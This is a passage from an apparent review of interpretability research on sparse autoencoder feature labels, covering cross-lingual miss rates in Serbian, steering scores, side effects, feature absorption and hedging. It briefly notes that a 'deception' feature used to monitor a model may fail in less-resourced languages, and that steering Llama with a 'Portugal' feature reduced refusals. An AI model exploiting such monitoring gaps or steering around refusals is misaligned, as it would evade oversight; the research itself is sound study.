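A feature, such as the "concert hall" feature in Gemma 2 2B, can be active on text unrelated to its label. A label can also fail when a text contains the concept but the feature is inactive. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, looked for such cases by changing the language and alphabet of sentences while keeping their meaning. The studied features have labels such as "damage" or "mice", which don't mention a language. If the features detect these concepts better in English than in Serbian, their labels omit this dependence on language.

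### One language in two alphabets

Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed table converts one alphabet into the other without loss. Researchers can therefore change the script without changing the language, wording or meaning. Most other languages don't allow this. Hindi in Latin letters, for example, has no single standard spelling, and models are trained on much less of it than of Hindi in Devanagari, its usual script.

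Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a set of professional translations, with about 100 each from news, educational texts and travel guides. Each sentence comes in four variants: English, Russian, Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin letters. Each variant has the original sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, for a total of 3,600 texts.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers of each language then corrected any that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases and 91% of the Russian ones, but only 71% of the Serbian ones. The main results for Serbian use the professional translations, so they do not depend on these paraphrases.

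The main model was Gemma 3 27B, which is larger than most models in this field of research, with public SAEs of 16,384 features per layer. Karne recorded which features were active on the last token of each text. With F(s) as the set of active features for text s, the overlap between two texts is the same ratio as in the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, shared features over features active on either:

J(s, s′) = |F(s) ∩ F(s′)| / |F(s) ∪ F(s′)|

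In layer 31, a text activated about 22 features on average. If two texts activate 22 features each and share 12, the overlap is 12/32, or about 0.38. The table gives the averages over all 62 layers.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
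| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

An English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it have almost nothing in common except their meaning. If each text had 22 features, the two would share about 12, compared with 5 for unrelated sentences. Their overlap was highest, at 0.57, in the lower-middle layers. This fits evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku that models share many features between languages in their middle layers. Results were broadly the same in Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama-3.1-8B, though the overlaps were lower in Llama.

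Changing the alphabet of a Serbian sentence affected the active features less than rewording an English sentence did. However, this comparison used the last token of each sentence, which is usually a full stop and is the same in both alphabets, so features for particular letters had little chance to appear. When Karne averaged over all tokens instead, the ordering was the same but the effect sizes were different.

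### Content features in Serbian

These overlaps describe whole sets of features. To test individual features, Karne selected ones that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, which suggests that they respond to its content. Their labels came from Neuronpedia, which has labels for four of the model's layers. A language model sorted the labels, and Karne kept only features whose labels were about content, not spelling, grammar or a particular language.

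Each case is a pair of one feature and one sentence. The miss rate for another version of the sentence is

miss rate = (pairs in which the feature is inactive on that version) / (all pairs)

The table shows the miss rates in Gemma 3 27B as percentages.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
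| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

In layer 53, the features missed Serbian sentences about 30% of the time, four times as often as they missed English paraphrases. They still responded largely to meaning, since they missed unrelated sentences in that layer about 95% of the time. One feature, labelled "mice", was active on a sentence about diabetic mice in English, Russian and Serbian written in Latin letters, but inactive on the same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic.

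The factor of four probably exaggerates the difference between languages. Karne chose features that were active in English and Russian, so the test could include a feature that works only in those two languages but not one that works only in English and Serbian. Selecting on Serbian and Russian instead would presumably raise the miss rate in English. Karne therefore treats the gap as an upper bound.

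Two other comparisons avoid this problem. English and Russian were both used to select the features, yet by layer 53 the features missed Russian twice as often as English. Serbian was not used in either alphabet, and the features missed Serbian Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Serbian Latin in layer 53, compared with 1.02 times in layer 16, although selecting on Russian should, if anything, have favoured Cyrillic.

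Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text a model has seen most. English makes up 40–45% of pages in a large public crawl of the web, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%. Serbian web text is about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic, according to a 2016 estimate. The miss rates rise as these shares fall, but the shares describe the web rather than Gemma's training text, and three languages are too few to separate the effect of the amount of text from the effects of other differences.

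The gap between Serbian and English was smaller in larger models. In the deepest layer tested in each model, the miss rate for Serbian was 54% in Gemma 3 1B, 33% in the 12B model and 26% in the 27B model, using labels from Gemini in all three. The English rates were between 6% and 10%. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that larger models share more features between languages. Karne did not repeat the miss-rate test on Llama.

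### When a miss is not the label's fault

A miss counts against the label only if the sentence contains the labeled concept. The formula uses only the feature's activity, so it does not account for this. Karne inspected 60 of the misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's most active examples in 92% of cases, but the concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences.

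In the other 42%, the label does not explain why the feature was active even in English and Russian. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. The label left out part of what activates the feature in English, so the mismatch was there before translation. This resembles the mismatched labels in CorrSteer.

The hand check can't be used to correct the miss rates, because it did not include cases where the feature remained active in Serbian. For example, if the overall miss rate is 30% and the concept is present in 58% of both the misses and the other cases, the miss rate among sentences that contain the concept is still 30%. If the concept is instead present in 90% of the other cases, that rate falls to about 22%. Karne was also the only annotator and could see which layer and alphabet each case came from.

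Measuring only the last token can also miss activity earlier in the sentence. The "mice" feature might be active on the Serbian word for mice in either alphabet but fade before the full stop, in which case the label would be right about the word. The average sentence has 26 tokens in English, 40 in Latin-script Serbian and 45 in Cyrillic, so the activity would often have to last longer in Serbian to be detected.

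Differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two alphabets, which is some evidence against this explanation. But that overlap was averaged over all layers and all active features, while the gap in miss rates was largest for content features in layer 53. Checking whether each missing feature was active on an earlier token of the Serbian sentence would show how many concepts the features really missed.

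Karne also raises the possibility that a more general feature, such as "animals", is active on the Serbian sentence instead of "mice". The model would then still represent the meaning, though less precisely, and the "mice" label would still not indicate that the feature is weak in Serbian.

How much this matters depends on what the label is for. Someone searching for text about mice may not mind missing some Serbian examples, but a "deception" feature used to monitor a model needs to work in every language the model writes, and a label derived from English examples doesn't show that it does. In experiments on language features, ablating a feature labelled "damage" could affect English and Russian more than Serbian, which nobody would expect from the label. Karne did not run such an ablation.

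### Brazil or the Portuguese language?

Language and topic are also hard to separate on the public pages where researchers look up features. On Neuronpedia, feature 270 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, an older and mostly English model, has two automatically generated labels that both describe mentions of Brazil. Neuronpedia also lists the tokens whose output scores the feature's direction raises most, including " Jiu", "ians", " Paulo", " Portuguese", "ão" and " Janeiro".

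Most of the list makes sense as English text about Brazil, although a search for features that promote " Portuguese" would find this one. "Brazilian" often comes before "Jiu-Jitsu", "ians" completes "Brazilians", and " Paulo" and " Janeiro" complete "São Paulo" and "Rio de Janeiro". The endings "ão" and "inho" are Portuguese, but they also occur in the names of Brazilian footballers in English sports reports.

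The promoted tokens and labels therefore suggest that the feature responds to a topic, but they don't show whether it is also active on Portuguese text about something else. Finding out would require examining the passages on which it is most active, including the exact tokens, and then testing it on Portuguese sentences unrelated to Brazil. The agreement between the two labels adds little evidence, because both labelling models probably saw much the same examples.

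Labels for the same feature can also disagree. Another GPT-2 Small feature, in layer 9, has two labels on Neuronpedia, one about Brazil and the other about a brand or type of food. The next table shows four features from one SAE on layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each has one label from Gemini 2.0 Flash and one from o4-mini, an OpenAI model.

| Feature | Label from Gemini | Label from o4-mini, shortened | Some of the most promoted tokens |
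|---|---|---|---|
| 57000 | "objective reporting" | Latin-derived endings found in Portuguese | "utral", "REFERENCES", " tweet" |
| 84717 | "involved" | Portuguese words | "actor", "рав", " deste" |
| 110491 | "para" | Portuguese text | "para", "Para", "to" |
| 130728 | "Portuguese fragments" | Portuguese function words | " pela", " della", " nella" |

The two Neuronpedia labels for feature 57000 look incompatible, but a response to one word ending could explain both. English news reports contain many words such as "federal", "national" and "official", which share a Latin-derived ending with many Portuguese adjectives. A labelling model might produce a label about objective reporting if it focused on the passages, or about word endings if it focused on the active tokens. This is only a guess. The passages where the feature is most active would show whether it responds to those endings, and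 testing it on opinionated Portuguese text and neutral English reports would help separate the two labels.

Its promoted tokens give no useful clue, because they all score only 0.05 or 0.06. Those scores are too low to support connecting "utral" with "neutral" and therefore with objective reporting. Feature 84717, labeled "involved" and Portuguese words on Neuronpedia, has equally low scores, and its promoted tokens have no clear theme.

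The other two features promote something more specific. On Neuronpedia, feature 110491 has a score of 0.13 for "para" and 0.09 for the English word "to", one of its translations, so "Portuguese text" is a poor description of what it promotes. Feature 130728 is the only one of the four whose labels match, but three of its four most promoted tokens on Neuronpedia are the Italian words " della", " nella" and " dalla". Turning it up could favour Italian as well as Portuguese, which neither label indicates.

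### What activates a feature and what it promotes

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish the text that activates a feature from the words the feature promotes, and propose a score for each. They studied randomly chosen features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

Both scores start from a list of 20 promoted tokens, which requires no text. The model turns its last residual-stream vector into a score for each possible next token by normalising it and multiplying it by a table of weights, one column per token. Arad and colleagues apply the same calculation to the feature's direction d. With uₜ as the column for token t,

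score of token t = normalise(d) · uₜ

Let L be the 20 tokens with the highest scores. To find what activates the feature, they take up to 100 passages on which it is strongly active and note the most active token in each. If T is the set of those tokens, the input score is the fraction of T that also appears in L:

S_in = |T ∩ L| / |T|

For the output score, they give the model the words "In my experience," and turn the feature up to a high value. They find the token in L that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If r is its rank, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, then

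P = (1 − r/V) p

S_out = P with steering − P without steering

The output score is close to 1 when steering makes one of the 20 tokens almost certain, and close to 0 when it has no effect on them.

A feature can have a high input score and a low output score, or the reverse. In Gemma 2, a feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary", and its 20 tokens are mostly forms of that word, so its input score is 0.82. Its output score is only 0.000005, and turning it up very high makes the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It promotes "hair", and at a suitable strength it makes the model mention hair in a fluent sentence.

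Few features scored high on both measures. Input scores were high in roughly the first half of the model, output scores in the last third, and both were low in between. A label written from activating text may therefore describe an early feature reasonably well but give little information about the effect of a late one. Chou and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B into Spanish and French most successfully in the last third of the model, where output scores are high.

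Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score helps choose features for steering. They steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B towards concepts from the AxBench benchmark. A language model rated whether the generated text contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, for a combined rating from 0 to 2. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31.

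They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that is relative to AxBench's published results. Relative to their own unfiltered features, scores improved by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Asking the model in the prompt scored about 1.07 in AxBench, far above the features' score in either layer.

The scores suit features for single words better than features for whole languages. A Portuguese feature might peak on 80 different words across 100 passages. L has only 20 tokens, so the input score cannot exceed 20/80, or 0.25, even if the feature responds only to Portuguese. If turning it up makes the next word Portuguese 90% of the time, but the most likely word in L has a probability of only 5%, the output score is about 0.05, and the feature fails the 0.1 threshold although it controls the language well. Adding up the probability of all Portuguese words would be a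 better test for such a feature.

### Reading effects from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, try to describe a feature's role from the weights of the SAE and the model, without collecting any activating text. They compare a feature's encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and its decoder direction with the weights that the model itself uses:

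1. They multiply the encoder weights by the model's vectors for input tokens, to estimate which tokens activate the feature.
2. They multiply the normalised decoder direction by the output weights, to find which tokens the feature promotes. This is the calculation that Arad and colleagues use.
3. They pass the decoder direction through the next layer's attention weights. This shows whether an active feature changes which earlier tokens a position reads from, or how strongly later positions read from it.

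The attention step can detect effects that don't show up in a feature's label or its list of promoted tokens. For instance, a feature that is active on Portuguese might help later tokens attend to the subject of a sentence. Ablating it could then hurt performance on a task even if the feature promoted no particular Portuguese word.

Liu and Deng count a feature as having a clear token meaning if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's own vectors, and if the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. On the output side, about 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B qualified. In both models, these features were most common in layers near the start and end. The percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set by hand, but the pattern across layers changed little when they varied the thresholds.

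In Llama-3.1-8B, which uses different weights for input and output tokens, many features in the early layers matched coherent sets of input tokens and almost none matched output tokens. By the last layer, more than half of the features promoted a coherent set of output tokens. Around layer 11, fewer than 1% of features had a coherent set of tokens for either input or output. The four features in the table above come from layer 11 of the instruction-tuned model, so the incoherent lists for features 57000 and 84717 are expected.

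To check the predictions, Liu and Deng set features to zero on the text that activated them most. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing a feature with a clear token meaning typically changed the score of its main token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing a comparable feature without such a meaning changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. Features that the weights linked to particular attention heads also had much larger effects on those heads than matched features did.

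So the weights predict some direct effects, but they are less useful for predicting what happens after the next attention layer, where other parts of the model can amplify, redirect or cancel the change. The requirement for similar spelling also puts language features at a disadvantage. A feature that promotes "que", "uma" and "não" has a coherent meaning for anyone who knows Portuguese, but the words look nothing alike. For language features, the requirement would need to be that the promoted tokens belong to the same language.

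### Better labels and better steering

If labels describe inputs and steering depends on outputs, features that are easier to label are not necessarily better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, compared ease of labelling with usefulness for steering for whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 3B, using five designs and six sparsity levels.

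To measure interpretability, Wang and colleagues had a language model label a sample of each SAE's features, then gave the labels a detection score, the fraction of correct predictions on new passages. To measure steering, they averaged AxBench ratings over 100 features per SAE. They then compared the two rankings of SAEs using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

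Tau was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Tau was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 features active per token, and slightly negative among some of the densest. Most language experiments use public SAEs that are also sparse, so the overall tau may understate the association for those SAEs, but the 0.54 estimate comes from only 15 SAEs.

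Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when turned up, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B and raised it by smaller factors in Gemma 2 9B. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering scores (tau) fell to 0.08, which is not clearly different from zero. They conclude that interpretability is a poor guide to steering where steering works best. But they also kept only the best-scoring group of features from each SAE, and choosing the best of several noisy scores can itself weaken a correlation.

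The result applies to whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a feature with a good label steers better than others in the same SAE. The closest evidence on individual features is from Paulo and colleagues, who found a slight tendency in the opposite direction in one layer of Gemma 2 9B.

The steering score also depends on the label, since AxBench rates whether the text contains the labelled concept. If turning up a feature labelled "legal documents" reliably made the model write in Portuguese, the feature would get a low score for steering towards legal documents despite its strong and consistent effect. A low steering score can therefore mean that the feature does little, that it damages the text, or that its label describes the wrong effect. Researchers studying language features need to tell these apart, and reading the steered text is a simple way to start.

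### Labels as a first guess

Labels are still useful. They narrow a huge dictionary to a manageable number of candidates with little effort. In 92% of the cases Karne inspected, the label was at least partly right about the feature's strongest examples, even though every feature inspected had missed a Serbian sentence. Wang and colleagues also defend labels as useful for work such as filtering training data, where the main question is what a text contains.

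The poor results of Zwirner and colleagues' first steering study, which picked features by label, suggest that labels are a weaker basis for choosing an intervention. Labels take little compute to produce, but that is no longer a strong reason to leave out effects, since the output score needs one short run of the model per feature and Liu and Deng's method needs no text at all. Karne proposes drawing the examples for a label from several languages and marking features that respond unevenly to translations of the same sentence. Nobody has tested whether this produces better labels, but marking the uneven features would be simple because one pass over a set of parallel sentences records every feature in a layer.

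A revised entry for the GPT-2 Small feature could state that it activates on mentions of Brazil in English text, that it promotes words that often follow "Brazil", "São" and "Rio de", and that its behaviour on Portuguese text is unknown. A researcher looking for a feature that controls Portuguese would then know to test it on Portuguese text before ablating it.

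## Why an intervention may do more than the label says

Suppose a researcher turns up a feature labelled "Portuguese" and the model makes more mistakes in English arithmetic. At least five things could cause this, and each would leave different evidence:

- The label is wrong or too narrow. The feature would also be active on some text that isn't Portuguese, or promote something other than Portuguese words, and a better description would predict the mistakes.
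- The feature's direction overlaps other directions. The mistakes would come with changes along those directions, and would disappear if the researcher removed the overlapping part before steering.
- The feature has absorbed another concept in Portuguese contexts. A general feature for that concept would be active on English text but silent on its Portuguese translation.
- Later layers use the language signal for other work. The model would make the same kinds of mistakes on Portuguese prompts that call for a different reading, without any intervention.
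- Any push of that size disturbs the model. Random directions of the same length would cause about as many mistakes.

Several of these can be true of one feature.

### When the label misses part of what a feature does

It is easier to judge a label with a list of everything that changes when the feature is turned up. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, made such lists for Gemma 2 2B. They add a feature's direction at layer 12 while the model writes 896 short continuations, then do the same without steering. They run the finished texts back through the model as far as layer 12 and use an SAE with 16,384 features to read them. If f(x) is the list of activations on a token, the effect of steering is

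y = (mean of f(x) over steered text) − (mean of f(x) over unsteered text)

Each entry of y belongs to one feature. The entries for features other than the intended one are the side effects.

One feature in this SAE is active on names of months, but steering with it makes the model write the digits of years. Chalnev and colleagues found that it is active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next, so the label "months" was too narrow. Later layers may also use the signal to predict the year, in which case two of the five explanations apply. Even a complete list can be hard to interpret. The largest entry in this feature's list, more than three times the next, belongs to a feature that is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning.

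For a language feature, the comparison would need a different baseline, because steering into Portuguese raises every feature for Portuguese words and grammar. Comparing the steered text with Portuguese translations of the unsteered text would remove most of those expected changes. The comparison could still miss arithmetic mistakes, because a wrong digit activates many of the same features as the right one.

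Chalnev and colleagues also use the lists to construct better steering vectors, a method they call SAE-targeted steering. They measured y for 50,000 directions from a larger SAE, setting each strength so that the model's loss rose by 0.5. They then fitted a linear rule, ŷ = xM + b, that predicts the effects of any direction x. To target feature j, they use

s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

and rescale s to length one. M_j is the column of M for the target feature, and the second term counteracts effects that steering tends to have whatever the direction.

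The formula has no separate penalty for each side effect, but Chalnev and colleagues suggest that the choice of strengths penalizes side effects indirectly. A direction that disturbs many features reaches the 0.5 rise in loss at a lower strength, so its effect on the target in the data is smaller.

One of their nine targets was French. They multiplied a rating for French by a rating for coherence, each between 0 and 1, and took the highest product across all strengths. In Gemma 2 2B, the French feature's own direction scored 0.06, the difference between average activations scored 0.27, and the targeted vector scored 0.32. In Gemma 2 9B, the scores were 0.33, 0.32 and 0.42, in the same order. A feature can therefore detect French well even if steering with its direction produces French poorly, as expected from the separate input and output scores of Arad and colleagues.

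A label can also describe an intervention's effect at one strength but not at another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B that is most active when the model disclaims human feelings. Moderate suppression reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%, as the label predicts. It also made the model write as "we" in every answer, up from 6% of answers. The vocabulary was almost as varied as usual, so this was a coherent change of style that the label did not predict.

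### Selective features with small effects

Researchers often choose language features by how selectively they respond to one language. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, compared selectivity with causal effect for ten features of GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences of the form "When Jane and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Jane". The ten features came from an SAE trained on such sentences, and each was strongly active when a particular name was the answer.

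Selectivity here is the feature's mean activation when its name is the answer, divided by its mean activation when the same name is the repeated one. The effect is how much removing the feature reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as that name's output score minus the other name's.

| Name | Selectivity | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
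| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| James | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| Carol | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| David | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

More selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. But with only ten features, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.88 to +0.10, and without Sid and Eve the correlation is only −0.24. Munigety describes the three most selective features as having the three smallest effects, which is inconsistent with the table, where Dan's effect is smaller than Adam's. The ratio is also unstable when a feature is almost inactive on the repeated name, because its denominator is then close to zero.

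The result is good evidence that high selectivity doesn't guarantee a large effect, but only weak evidence that higher selectivity generally means a smaller effect. It also may not apply to languages, where the monolinguality score uses a difference instead of a ratio.

A second experiment by Munigety may matter more for language features. Rewording the sentences left the features about as active but reduced the average effect of removing one from 0.89 to 0.42. Similarly, a Portuguese feature could be active on every Portuguese prompt but influence the answer on only some of them, so a test with a single prompt format may miss or exaggerate a side effect.

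### How overlap spreads an effect

Overlap is the easiest explanation to calculate. Let d be the Portuguese direction and e another direction, both of length one, with a cosine of 0.3 between them. Suppose a token's vector is x = 10e, ignoring its other components. The reading along d is then 10 × 0.3 = 3, even though the text has nothing to do with Portuguese.

Directional ablation subtracts 3d. The new reading along e is

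e·(10e − 3d) = 10 − 3 × 0.3 = 9.1

Steering by 40 along d gives

e·(10e + 40d) = 10 + 40 × 0.3 = 22

Ablation lowers e's reading of 10 by 0.9, and steering raises it by 12. In general, ablation removes a fraction of the reading equal to the square of the cosine, here 9%. Steering adds the strength times the cosine whether or not e was active, so on a token where e should read 0, it reads 12, which is higher than the original 10. At a cosine of 0.1, ablation removes only 1% of the reading, but steering by 40 still adds 4. An effect caused by overlap should therefore usually be much larger under steering than under ablation.

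By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative, so steering by 40 along a random direction would change the reading along e by about 0.8. A random vector of the same length is a good control for this explanation because it disturbs the model by the same total amount but almost never has a cosine as high as 0.3 with a chosen direction.

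A changed reading matters only if later layers respond to it. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, approximates the change in a later feature j as

Δu_j ≈ α (g_j·d)

where α is the strength and g_j is the gradient of feature j, which points in the direction of change that would raise it fastest. If d has a sizeable inner product with many of these gradients, the effect spreads to many later features.

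Duan tested whether these side effects are predictable by steering with 300 features in each of four models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, Duan counted how many features in a later layer changed by more than a threshold, relative to the total change in the output scores. Statistics available before steering, such as how close other features' directions are to the feature's own, predicted the side effects better than the feature's frequency or typical activation did. In Llama, the features predicted to have few side effects did affect fewer later features on new text. The prediction was weaker in Gemma and brought only a partial benefit.

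This supports the idea that geometry contributes to side effects, though the most useful statistic differed between models. In GPT-2 small it was the crowding of directions, while in Pythia-70M the number of features disturbed depended more on how broadly the direction affected the output scores. The experiments used English Wikipedia text and a strength of 1. That would be a very small change in a later layer of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, where Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average vector length of 772. The approximation is most accurate for small changes and may fail at the strengths that switch a model's language.

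### Features that absorb another concept

Overlap involves two directions that both have their own features. In feature absorption, one feature takes over part of another's role. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *A is for Absorption* with a spelling task. They gave Gemma 2 2B a word such as "dog", asked for its first letter, and looked for SAE features that track the letter.

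One feature in layer 3 appears to mean "starts with S". It is active on most such words but inactive on "short", although the model can identify that word's first letter. A feature for the word "short" is active instead. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for the letter S, about a fifth of the first feature's, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of the S signal.

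Chanin and colleagues then ablated features on the word "short". Removing the "short" feature harmed the spelling answer far more than removing any other. The large effect disappeared when they took the S direction out of that feature and repeated the ablation. The feature for a word was therefore supplying information about a letter, which isn't part of its label.

Absorption happens because SAE training favors using few features. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are at right angles, and the token "short" has a strength of 1 along both. Two separate features reconstruct the token's vector perfectly with a total activation of 2, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them also reconstructs it perfectly, but with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. One feature can replace the two because "short" always starts with S, so the "short"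 feature never needs to appear without the "starts with S" feature.

Languages form the same kind of hierarchy. Every Portuguese text is also in a Romance language, so a "Portuguese" feature could absorb a general Romance signal. The SAE's Romance feature would then be active on Spanish, French and Italian but not on Portuguese. Setting the Portuguese feature to zero would remove both signals, and the model might get worse at gendered articles as well as Portuguese vocabulary.

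The absorbed concept does not have to be a language. A feature for questions in Portuguese could absorb the general direction for questions. If a labelling model identified only the language, it would label the feature "Portuguese", but setting the feature to zero could make the multilingual model treat a Portuguese question as a statement. Setting it to zero would not affect English questions, but directional ablation might weaken the question signal in them too, because the feature's direction now contains part of that signal.

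Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and larger and sparser SAEs had more of it. They didn't test languages. Their measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, because by then attention has copied the first letter to the end of the prompt. To measure absorption in late-layer language features, researchers would have to ablate at the token where the model is about to choose its next word.

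An SAE with too few features can also cause this kind of problem, because it mixes concepts that tend to occur together, as *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows. In one toy example, a rarer concept appears only alongside a more common one, in a fifth of the common one's occurrences. An SAE with a single feature learns a direction that points mainly along the common concept but has a component about a quarter as large along the rarer one. If the common concept were Portuguese and the rarer one legal language, steering by 40 would also push the model by almost 10 towards legal language.

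Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, and absorption from the pressure to use few features. Hedging therefore gets worse in smaller dictionaries, and absorption in larger ones. In Gemma 2 2B, even an SAE with 65,536 features had some hedging. Retraining the SAE at several sizes would help tell the two apart. As the dictionary grows, a shrinking legal component would suggest hedging, and a general feature that stops activating in more and more Portuguese contexts would suggest absorption.

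### What later layers do with the language signal

A feature can have a correct label and a clean direction and still affect other tasks, because the language of a text is useful to a model for more than choosing words. For example, "1.500" usually means fifteen hundred in Portuguese but one and a half in English, so a model that reads numbers correctly in both languages has to combine the digits and punctuation with a signal for the language. Turning up a Portuguese feature on an English arithmetic problem could then make the model read "1.500" as fifteen hundred, even if every later layer works normally.

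In that case, the extra mistakes should involve numbers with a full stop or comma, and problems with only small whole numbers should be unaffected. Researchers could also copy the outputs of later attention heads from an unsteered run into the steered one, a few heads at a time. If restoring certain heads fixed the arithmetic while the answer stayed in Portuguese, the mistakes would depend on how those heads process the language signal.

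A change in behaviour under intervention does not by itself establish this explanation. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how an intervention can connect two directions that the model itself never connects. It starts with a thought experiment about a model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. An added neuron records whether the subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1), but no later part of the model uses this neuron's value, so it can't affect the output.

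An intervention could instead use a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls whether the verb is plural. In (gender, number) coordinates, a sentence about a man is (−1, 0), one about a woman is (1, 0), and the halfway direction is u = (1, 1)/√2. The two sentences have readings of −0.71 and 0.71 along u. Giving the man's sentence the woman's reading adds 1.41u, or (1, 1), which moves it to (0, 1). If changing the number coordinate from 0 to 1 is enough to make the verb plural, the model writes "the man are". The experiment then appears to show that gender controls the verb, although in this model it does not.

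Sutter and colleagues then found real cases with a method that searches for directions whose values can be swapped between two runs. In Pythia-1B, they found a way to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found two dimensions that seemed to store whether the units in an addition such as 27 + 64 carry over to the tens. Swapping the values in these dimensions changed the tens digit as predicted. But removing both dimensions lowered accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%.

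The small drop suggests that the model hardly needs those dimensions for addition. This isn't conclusive, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, and 98.8% is slightly outside the usual variation among the random pairs. Sutter and colleagues didn't test SAEs, but they speculate that a single SAE feature could also combine an input signal with an unrelated output direction.

A "Portuguese" feature could be active on Portuguese text and shorten answers when turned up, even if the model never uses the language signal to set answer length. Researchers therefore need evidence from normal operation, as well as from steering, to support the claim that later layers use the signal this way. If they do, removing the feature should lengthen answers on ordinary Portuguese text, unless the model has a second copy of the signal.

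### When any push disturbs the model

A large enough vector will harm a model's output whatever it represents. This could explain why Llama 3.1 8B lost a few points on question answering when steered into another language, since that experiment did not test random directions for comparison.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made such a comparison in Qwen3-1.7B. They suppressed three features together, all related to introspection and wonder, and asked for ordinary things such as a recipe for tomato soup. Some answers kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. Suppressing only one feature at the same coefficient left the recipes intact. But suppressing three features changed the model's vectors more than suppressing one, so they also tried 50 random directions, scaled to change the vectors' length and angle about as much as the three features did together.

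The codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers when the researchers suppressed the three features, in none of 360 when they suppressed other sets of three, and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The size of the push therefore can't explain this particular failure.

But random directions also reduced the variety of the vocabulary, to 65% of its normal level, compared with 56% for the three features. Researchers who measured only vocabulary would have attributed most of the damage to the size of the intervention, while researchers who counted only codes would have attributed nearly all of it to the features.

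Steering Llama 3.1 8B with a feature labelled "Portugal" reportedly made it write Portuguese and also refuse less. Steering with random directions also reduced refusals, though somewhat less.

### Testing one Portuguese feature

No published experiment separates all five explanations for a language feature, but an experiment using existing tools could. Gemma 2 9B would be a suitable model because it has public SAEs and solves most school mathematics problems in English.

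*Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) describes two ways to rank features on parallel sentences: by the difference between the target language and the average over all the others, or by the difference between the target language and English. If the target is Portuguese, both methods can pick a feature that it shares with Spanish, so the researcher should also check the feature on Spanish.

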